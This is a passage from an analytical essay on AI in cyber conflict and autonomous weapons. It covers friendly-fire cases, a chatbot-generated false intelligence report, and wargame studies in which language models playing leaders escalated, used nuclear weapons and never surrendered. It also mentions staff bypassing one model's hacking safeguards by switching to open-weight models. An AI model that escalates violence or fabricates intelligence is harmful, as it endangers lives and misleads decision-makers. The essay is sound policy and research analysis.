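Dave Chismon of the NCSC takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The November 2026 outages illustrate the problem. An attacker who breaks something has often achieved their aim, whereas a bank that installs a hurried repair may lock out its own customers. Hugging Face staff met a different restriction when they tried to analyse the break-in with Anthropic's models. The safeguards against hacking blocked them, and they had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

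Maschmeyer and Chismon hardly disagree about the next few years. In the longer run, Maschmeyer's claim that AI lacks creativity looks weaker after Zero Energy, where the Astra models did original research. His claim about deception still stands, mainly because the models had nobody to deceive there. Even if he is right about both, the benefits may be uneven. He expects the organisations with the most data to gain the most, and a small town's waterworks is not one of them. Panetta warned about water and electricity, which often depend on old equipment that its owners cannot easily switch off to repair.

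Maschmeyer also raises a possibility at odds with his reassuring conclusion. If defensive AI learns to recognise an attacker's methods after one use, the attacker may put everything into a single enormous attack while the methods still work. Such an attack would be closer to a cyber Pearl Harbor than anything on record, and he thinks it would carry the greatest risk of getting out of control.

Dubber and Lazar's most practical advice is sound whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They want power and water companies to keep manual controls, which even a very good hacking model cannot tamper with, and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. Manual controls helped in Ukraine in 2015 and at American water companies in July 2026.

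### Immature weapons

When attackers hold back because an attack is technically difficult, their restraint lasts only as long as the difficulty does. Some of the difficulty of hacking seems to be disappearing within a few years. Anyone reassured by the present calm over autonomous weapons should therefore say how much of that calm depends on the weapons being immature.

Some of the reasons for caution about military AI clearly depend on its current limits. Engineers are trying to solve both the testing problems that Horowitz described and the shortage of wartime data that Lindsay stressed. Horowitz observed that armed forces want equipment that works, which is a reason for them to be cautious while it is unreliable but to buy more once it works well in trials. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions is different, because better software does not by itself remove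 a president's reasons for wanting the final say.

Better technology could also prevent accidents, which makes weapons a more complicated case than hacking. A more capable sensor would mistake fewer flashes of sunlight for missiles. But governments would probably deploy more patrols if they trusted them more. If the chance of an accident in each encounter fell to a tenth of its current level and the number of encounters grew tenfold, the overall risk would stay almost the same.

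## Does restraint survive when machines act first?

Once armed forces trust autonomous weapons enough to deploy them in large numbers, the risk of a flash war depends largely on what happens after one of them makes a mistake. People who discount flash war warnings expect leaders to hold back, as they did after cyber attacks, while those who reject the comparison with cyber attacks think the fighting could spread before any leader can intervene. There is no known case of two hostile automated forces meeting in a crisis. But highly automated weapons have caused accidents, and researchers have used games to study how a confrontation between two such forces might unfold.

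The evidence bears on three questions: whether losing a machine provokes a government less than losing a person, whether machines choose escalation when they make the decisions, and whether leaders can halt an exchange that has already begun. It is easy to mistake a reassuring answer to one for reassurance on all three.

### Patriots over Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, its software classifies them, and in automatic mode it can launch missiles without a person ordering the shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

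The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, writes that the Patriot system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide, and fired. The crew kept a human in the loop, but they could only accept or reject the software's label, and they had very little to check it against. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

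Two days later, an American F-16's instruments warned the pilot that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. In an account kept by the AI Incident Database, a television reporter travelling with the battery said that everybody there thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

On 2 April a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence headquarters, which also misidentified it. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Central Command's summary, also in the AI Incident Database, says these reports made operators at all three sites increasingly confident. The agreement did not justify that confidence, because similar software watching the same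 aircraft can easily make the same error three times. Scharre adds in *Army of None* that the crew then readied its launchers without meaning to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the whole campaign, and two of them, or 18 percent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Even this tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong shots because the batteries had only nine Iraqi missiles to engage. The share would be higher in a crisis before a war, because every attack that an automated defence detects is a false alarm as long as neither side has attacked.

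The US Army, like the armed forces Horowitz describes, presumably wanted equipment that works. Yet tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected, and Hawley found that the crews' training never included this information. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust it "without question". As threats became more sophisticated, upgrades gradually turned the operators into supervisors of an automatic system, without any single decision to hand over control. *Machine Failing* (2024) also traces the shootdowns to earlier years, and to the way the military buys and develops software.

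The shootdowns stopped after commanders changed the rules. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, they barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal. These changes took three incidents in about ten days, even though the forces shared a command and wanted to protect each other. The British government also had no reason to suspect that the Americans had meant to kill the Tornado's crew. Two hostile fleets would have no common commander, and each would suspect the other of firing on purpose.

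Iran's response to an attack by the American cruiser *Vincennes* is a better guide to how hostile states behave. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its automated combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were already fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was diving towards them. Iran called the attack deliberate, but it did not retaliate against the American navy, and within weeks it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. A government can evidently hold back after a very deadly mistake if it has time to think and a strong reason to avoid another war.

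Mistakes like those of 2003 still happen. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. Both airmen ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September that the report was false, in their CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

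CNN's account of a U.S. operation to intercept a Chinese ship rests on four anonymous sources. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst used intelligence about the ship's manifest to question a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look as reliable as any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

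CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The published accounts give no timetable, but assembling a boarding team and sending up aircraft takes a while, so officials probably had hours rather than seconds to find the mistake.

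One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This is one person's opinion, and the case of another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched its containers in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The bad intelligence, produced without a chatbot, made China furious but did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous, since nobody had agreed to it, a war was going on nearby, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993. Even then, a war would have required several more bad decisions.

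The episode is more worrying as a test of human oversight. People who want a human in the loop usually picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. The analyst was also a human in the loop. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick observed in experiments. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always ignored where their information came from, but she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

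An experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, suggests who is most likely to trust AI too much. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Armed forces adopting AI in a hurry will have many people with this limited knowledge.

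Even a careful person needs time to check. Keating reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of an AI-supported command system called Maven. One target was a primary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, mostly children, probably because of outdated data in the system. The strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone had for each decision, because many people worked in parallel and some of the checking was done earlier. Still, the faster such a system proposes targets, the closer its supervisors come to having only a minute, as the Patriot crew did.

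None of this was a flash war. In the case of the ship, no machine fired or reacted to another machine, and people working at an ordinary pace caught the error. The case is better evidence of how a crisis might begin than of whether one could run out of control.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI on board had chosen the target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains how such drones are thought to work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station. As it gets close, software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picks the exact target.

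According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. It had no antenna for receiving orders, so the people who launched it could only have called off the attack before take-off.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good, but it comes from one side in a war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas, and none of the roughly six drones in the group had been transmitting. They also found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the parts in the newspaper's photographs were its own. However, the computers in those photographs came from two other drones in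 the attack, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people.

This drone barely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. People made the most important decision, to attack a petrol station in a city, and the machine chose what to hit when it got there. The attack shows that a cheap machine can choose a target badly enough to kill the wrong people, which is one ingredient of a flash war. The other is a second machine that shoots back, and this drone had no opponent to react to.

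By late 2026 armed forces were delegating some decisions to machines much more widely than others.

| What the machine does | What a person decides | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a target in the last stretch of flight | Which object to hit | Large-scale use by Russia and Ukraine |
| Picks the object after reaching the area | Which place to attack | Russian and Ukrainian tests, and attacks by some newer Russian drones |
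| Suggests targets or drafts plans | Whether to approve them | Wartime use by the United States and Israel |
| Fires at incoming missiles or aircraft | Whether to switch on automatic mode | In service for decades |
| Fights an opposing autonomous force | Whether to deploy it | No confirmed public case |

Only a small share of drones are autonomous. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones carried out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but a person still chose the target in most of them. Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Ukraine says Russia has been doing the same in Zaporizhzhia since May.

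Military use of AI is advancing quickly. In March 2026 an expert told Euronews that Russia's military AI was less sophisticated than China's and that Russia was even less likely to have autonomous weapons (*AI on the battlefield*, 2026). The Zaporizhzhia strike came four months later. On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn.

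The victims of the Zaporizhzhia drone and of NotPetya had no machine set to retaliate, so the calm after unintended cyber damage came only partly from restraint. That protection can disappear quickly. In 2003, the F-16 pilot fired after a friendly radar beam set off a warning in his cockpit.

### Losing a drone

The best evidence that losing a machine provokes a weaker response than losing people comes from "Wargame of Drones", a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ordinary war games are hard to learn from because each one is different. Lin-Greenberg gave separate teams the same crisis and changed only whether the aircraft they lost to enemy fire was a drone or had people on board. He calls this method experimental wargaming.

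Teams that lost a drone were more restrained in their response than teams that lost a crewed aircraft, largely because nobody on their side had died. But they were also more willing to send drones on risky missions. Drones may therefore cause more confrontations while making each one milder.

These games involve few teams, and the players know they will not have to explain anything to an angry public. But real events are consistent with the games' results. President Trump gave the lack of deaths as a reason for holding back in June 2019. In March 2023, a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and kept flying over the area. The two countries were the largest nuclear powers, and relations between them were very hostile at the time. The American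 response would probably have been harsher if the Russian pilot had killed an American pilot.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, points to a drawback of this restraint. They ran a war game in which China faced the United States and Japan in a future conflict, and both sides had autonomous forces. The results suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This makes sense, because an attacker who expects little reaction to the loss of a drone has less reason to hold fire, so restraint could make a first shot more likely.

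There is reasonably good evidence that governments usually tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. But in all the cases behind that evidence, people chose the response. The boats in the hypothetical strait would respond less forcefully to the loss of an uncrewed boat only if somebody had written that into their rules. A programmer who wants a swarm to survive may well write rules for a more forceful response, because an attack on one boat is a sign that the others are next.

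### Language models in a crisis

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have played leaders in several simulated crises. The first well-known study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, including Schneider, appeared in 2024. Eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in a calm world, after an invasion and after a cyber attack.

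All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, even from a calm start. They often built up their forces, which led to arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to behave like an assistant. These models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful for its method and as a baseline.

It also had no human players. In another study, Max Lamparth and colleagues, again including Schneider, had 214 national security experts play teams of advisers in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' overall choices resembled the experts' in many ways, but the models could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario could also alter the models' behaviour considerably, so a model that looks sensible in one exercise may behave quite differently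 in another.

In a 2026 preprint, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The models almost always threatened nuclear use, according to Euronews. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in fully to its opponent, even when it was losing. At most, the models reduced the violence for a time.

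GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This matters for military crises, where leaders often believe they have to act before a certain moment. Testing the model only without a deadline would have given misleading reassurance.

The two sets of games differ too much to show that these models are ten times as warlike as people. Only 9 percent of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' games used nuclear weapons in the more severe scenario, but each team wrote a single plan and never faced a live opponent. Payne's models played many turns against an opponent that responded. The models also had no citizens to lose and may well have treated the exercise as a strategy game. Newer versions had replaced all three models by the end of 2026, and the newer ones may be more cautious or just better at winning.

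A bigger difficulty is that the systems in these games do a different job from the software in a weapon. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone recognised objects and did not assess credibility or threats. The simulations are more relevant to the advice that commanders receive, especially since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for AI to support decisions from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Aggressive advice would be most dangerous if it reached an officer who trusts the machine too much, but none of the three studies tested this combination.

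So the evidence only partly shows how machines would choose. Language models escalate readily in some games, and how much they escalate depends on the model and the situation. But a flash war can start even if the machines don't tend to escalate. In the hypothetical strait, a perfectly peaceful language model at headquarters would not have changed what happened in the first ten seconds.

### Calling a halt

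Much less is known about whether leaders could stop an exchange once it had begun. Officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, but nobody had fired yet. In 2003 the Patriots' commanders prevented later accidents but did not stop the ones in progress. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could not receive an order to turn back.

One of the few known cases of an automated weapon reacting to another ship's defences occurred in February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq fired a missile at a group of Western ships, and the American battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radars. The automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, mistook the chaff for a target and opened fire. A few rounds hit the *Missouri* within seconds, before an officer could prevent the damage, but nobody died. Nothing on the *Missouri* was set to treat the *Jarrett* as an enemy,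 so nothing fired back.

RAND's war game went further than any of these accidents. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, as Scharre and Altmann and Sauer had predicted. But it was only one game, and its designers had to invent how the machines would behave, so different rules might have led to a different result. It is better treated as a demonstration that knowledgeable players can escalate unintentionally than as an estimate of how often they would.

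The players' choices before the escalation may be more informative, since they depended less on invented technology. The players set their forces to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Horowitz is probably right that leaders like to keep their options open, but in a crisis a leader can gain an advantage by visibly giving up an option, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. Lonergan's concern about weapons that nobody can call back also applies here. The RAND researchers also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

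Besides having little time, a leader who has switched on full autonomy to impress an enemy will find it hard to switch it off, because doing so looks like backing down. The leader may therefore not use even a reliable off switch in the first few minutes.

Altmann and Sauer are right that rivals cannot rehearse such a clash, but allies could rehearse part of it. Two friendly navies could bring automated boats armed with simulated missiles close together, keep their rules secret from each other, and let a false alarm start an exchange. They could then measure how long officers took to notice, how many simulated shots the boats fired in the meantime, and how often the order to stop arrived in time. An enemy's software would behave differently, but people would probably need about as long to understand what was happening.

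## What decades without the predicted event can show

Until somebody rehearses a clash between automated forces, people will judge the flash war warning partly by how earlier warnings turned out. By the end of 2026, 35 years had passed since Schwartau's testimony to Congress without a cyber Pearl Harbor. That is strong evidence against the view that an attack was coming soon, but much weaker evidence against the view that such attacks are rare or would happen only in a war between major powers.

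### Thirty-five quiet years

The simplest calculation assumes that the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor, *p*, is the same every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of 35 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^35. This is 2.5 percent if *p* is 10 percent and 70 percent if *p* is 1 percent, so 35 years without one would be very surprising at the higher annual risk but ordinary at the lower.

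Statisticians often calculate the value of *p* at which 35 years without the event would have had only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^35 = 0.05 gives about 8 percent, known as the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule of thumb like this to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because none of their own patients has died from it.

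The upper bound of 8 percent a year is not an estimate of the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor. Planning as if it were would mean assuming a 57 percent chance of one within ten years, and nothing in the record supports that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such caution can backfire when people use the bound to make decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead.

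Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate by starting with every possible yearly chance of an event as equally likely, then adjusting to the record. After *S* events in *T* years, the estimated chance of an event next year is (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). With no events in 35 years, that is 1/37, or about 2.7 percent. The chance of ten more quiet years is 36/37 × 37/38 × … × 45/46 = 36/46, so the chance of at least one cyber Pearl Harbor in those ten years is 10/46, or about 22 percent.

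Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the rule's result depends on how time is divided into trials. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 33 percent chance of one in the next decade if the past decade counts as a single trial, but 48 percent if it counts as ten. In their corrected formula, the chance of no event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For cyber Pearl Harbor, this gives a ten-year risk of 10/45, still about 22 percent, so the correction barely changes the estimate.

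A more serious problem is that the rule works as if one event had already happened, so it exaggerates the risk of anything very rare. For example, France has not invaded Britain since 1991, so the rule also gives a 22 percent chance of an invasion in the next ten years. People reject that figure because they know a lot about France and Britain. Knowledge of hackers' abilities and governments' motives should likewise count for more than the formula.

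The record is more useful for comparing forecasters. Suppose one expert put the yearly chance at 10 percent, another put it at 0.5 percent, and a listener in 1991 found them equally believable. After 35 years without the event, the listener should give the first expert a 3 percent chance of being the correct one. If the first expert had said 1 percent instead, the listener should still give that expert a 46 percent chance.

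In a 2015 column for the computing association USENIX, the security researcher Dan Geer argued that days without a "Digital Pearl Harbor" do not make one less likely. In September 2001, a virus called Nimda was spreading rapidly and leaving a way into every computer it infected. An older virus, E911, made modems repeatedly dial the American emergency number. Geer thought that anyone who combined the two could have jammed emergency lines across the country overnight, and that only luck prevented it. He is right that a quiet day does not reduce the danger, but when nobody knows how great the danger is, quiet days are evidence that it is smaller than people feared. A count of catastrophes also leaves out near misses, which are evidence of greater danger.

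Geer also worried that the worst attack so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible, because damage in connected systems can have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme events are more common than ordinary experience suggests. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, suggests that losses should be limited because people can reverse much of the damage. He estimates that four recent cyber catastrophes cost $8–10 billion in total, while natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone. This limit does not apply to missiles, because the damage they do cannot be reversed in the same way.

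### Which years count

Healey and Jervis's idea of situational stability conflicts with the assumption that the event is equally likely every year. If hacking is most dangerous in a crisis between major powers, most of the 35 years hardly tested the prediction. If, for example, only three of them were years of open war between major cyber powers, solving (1 − *p*)^3 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 63 percent on the chance of the event in each such year.

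Three is only an illustration. A strict count would be zero, because the United States, China and Russia have not openly fought each other in this period. A looser count might include all of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which had lasted nearly five years.

Statisticians call the number of chances an event had to happen its exposure. The choice of exposure changes the answer enormously.

| What counts as one chance | Number without the event | 95 percent upper bound |
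|---|---|---|
| A cyber incident in the European database | 4,817 | 0.06 percent per incident |
| A calendar year since 1991 | 35 | 8 percent per year |
| A serious attempt to destroy machinery or cut off power | 10, as an illustration | 26 percent per attempt |
| A year of open war between major cyber powers | 3, as an illustration | 63 percent per year |
| A crisis encounter between two hostile autonomous forces | No confirmed case | None below 100 percent |

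Most of the incidents in the first row were spying or harassment and could never have become a cyber Pearl Harbor, so the row is less reassuring than it looks. Geer's column discusses Eric Jardine's related argument that people should measure cyber crime against the growing size of the internet. Geer agreed in principle but doubted that anyone could count everything that might have gone wrong.

The right measure of exposure depends on why the event has not happened, which statistics alone cannot determine. If hacking is too difficult, every serious attempt is a useful test, even in peacetime. But if governments have held back because they feared a war, only the times when that fear was weak are useful tests. People who cite 35 quiet years as evidence have therefore already assumed an explanation for them.

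Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a war between major powers in the next decade, and a 30 percent chance that such a war would include a cyber Pearl Harbor. The risk of a cyber Pearl Harbor in such a war is then 3 percent over the decade. A long peace may be some evidence about the chance of war, but it is very little evidence about whether a war would include such an attack.

The record for autonomous weapons is shorter still. Counting from Scharre's 2016 report gives ten years without a flash war, an upper bound of 26 percent a year and a Laplace estimate of about 8 percent. For most of those years hardly anyone had weapons that could fight a flash war, so the lack of one is not reassuring. If only encounters between hostile autonomous forces count, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of a flash war in the first one, but that is just the rule's starting assumption and no reason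 for alarm.

### Did the warnings work?

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur told a story about a German town where people heard that rats would come in the year 1000. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, no rats came, and the town's leaders complained that they had paid for nothing. To find out whether the money was wasted, they would have had to compare their town with a similar one that hired nobody.

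Some cyber targets are like that second town, such as the Polish wind and solar farms that still used their factory passwords. Hackers got into those farms and into the American networks that Volt Typhoon targeted, so good defences cannot be the main reason no catastrophe has happened.

The warnings may also have worked by encouraging the United States to prepare to retaliate. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, thinks capable attackers hold back partly because they might face "massive retaliation". But American bombers and missiles were frightening long before anyone spoke of an electronic Pearl Harbor, so the warnings probably added only a little to deterrence.

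### Vague warnings and interested warners

Few of the cyber warnings came with a date. One exception was James Clapper's statement to Congress, quoted in the 2013 newspaper article *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, that there was a "remote chance" of a major attack on American infrastructure within two years. He meant an attack causing long-term, widespread disruption, such as a regional power cut. No such attack came, so this calm official forecast held up.

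A Hewlett-Packard executive whom Geer quotes was less careful, saying in 2015 that a "devastating" attack was likely within five years. The 2017 NotPetya attack fails Panetta's tests, but a company that lost hundreds of millions of dollars might well call it devastating. RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (2020) noted that, according to some, the catastrophe had already happened twice in two months.

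These predictions are too vague for anyone to work out how often the experts were right. People who warn of a flash war could avoid this problem by naming an event and a date. For instance, they could predict that by 2035 uncrewed boats from two countries will exchange fire and kill somebody before an officer intervenes.

Some people who issue these warnings also have something to gain from them. In a 2012 article also called *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, the former Air Force pilot John Robb dismissed the phrase as "just a funding term". Lewis recalls that somebody asked a man who had written one of the first reports why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it clearly was not going to happen. The man replied that he had hoped to scare people into action.

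A warning is almost worthless as evidence if the person giving it would have done so whether or not the danger was real. But discounting the warning does not make the danger any smaller, and the listener still has to consider the other evidence. Some people also gain from playing a danger down. A company that sells autonomous boats, for example, has no incentive to publicise how they might start a war.

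### Air attack before 1939

British planners between the wars had a small record of actual air raids to work from. German raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the British official history, explains how this record led to a forecast of catastrophe. In 1924 the Air Staff used the raids of 1917–18 to estimate 50 casualties for each ton of bombs. Officials kept multiplying by 50 as estimates of the German air force grew. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

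That year the planners assumed that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Psychiatrists thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

The mass attacks on London began in September 1940, a year later than the planners had feared, and were much lighter. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* gives a total of 60,595 civilians killed in the United Kingdom over the whole war, about a tenth as many as the planners had expected in two months. The warnings helped a little, because evacuation reduced casualties among children, but the toll was lower mainly because the Germans dropped fewer bombs than expected and the bombs did less harm.

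People also coped better than the experts had predicted. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, thinks air power theorists made the same mistake as people who expect a cyber attack to paralyse a country. The theorists thought modern cities were too complex and fragile to survive a sudden shock. When power cuts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, they replied that a deliberate attack would be different.

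Matthew Dallek draws nearly the opposite lesson in the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*. Early fears of bombing went far beyond what aircraft could do, until the Second World War brought the firebombing of Dresden and Tokyo and the atomic bombs. He expects cyber war to catch up with people's fears similarly. The two accounts are compatible, since the forecast for Britain was badly wrong, but within five years bombers were killing people on the scale the forecasters had imagined.

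This history also shows the danger of estimating risk by counting peaceful years. By the end of 1939, Britain had gone 21 years without an air raid killing a civilian. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of such a death in 1940 at 1/23, or about 4 percent. Enemy action killed 23,767 civilians in Great Britain that year. The 21 years passed without such deaths mainly because Britain and Germany were at peace for nearly all of them.

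### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalled fears of power cuts, dry taps and vanished bank records. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cited an estimate that the world spent as much as $500 billion on the problem. Hardly anything went wrong when 2000 arrived. In Australia and New Zealand, the worst reported failure was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions a more serious failure, an American spy satellite that stopped working for a few days.

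The US Senate's Y2K committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". But many places that had barely prepared also had few failures, as did unprepared small businesses. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem.

The research company IDC estimated that exaggeration had cost the world $70 billion. Basil Logan, who had led New Zealand's preparations, told Barton that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. This objection does not apply to Italy. Another defence of the spending is that unprepared countries benefited from American repairs. That may be partly true of shared software, but Quiggin notes that it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people had to check huge numbers of individual devices.

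Some Y2K failures stayed hidden. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public knew of almost none. These hidden faults support Quiggin's view that most organisations could have waited and repaired things as they broke. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to work all the time.

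Quiggin also thought the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Many accounting systems were already handling dates in 2000, and consultants had expected about a third of all failures to come in 1999. Since no critical system had failed, his best estimate for 2000 was no critical failures. That was too confident, for the same reason that a surgeon should not trust a short run of successes. But the lack of failures was much better evidence than 35 years without a cyber Pearl Harbor, because computers were already processing the dates that people feared would make them fail.

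### Pandemics before 2020

Experts on infectious disease had also raised false alarms. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In 2009 another swine flu did spread around the world but was much milder than many had feared, and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. That was fewer than in the panel's scenario, but the panel was right about the kind of disaster and how badly prepared many countries were.

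Earlier false alarms about pandemics were weak evidence against the warning of a new one. Flu pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and new viruses kept passing from animals to people. No government had to decide to start a pandemic, so fear of retaliation could not prevent one. Lewis cites Covid-19 as a real catastrophe and argues that catastrophes are harder to cause on purpose. A flash war would fall between a pandemic and a deliberate cyberattack. Nobody would have to want it, but governments would first have to build the weapons and deploy them near each other.

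### The cost of being wrong

False alarms take attention away from other dangers. In *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, Lawson and Middleton argue that the fear of attacks on infrastructure helped Russia surprise the United States in 2016. Quartz's *The threat of a cyber Pearl Harbor is a red herring* argues that preparing for a distant doomsday does not protect companies from everyday hacking.

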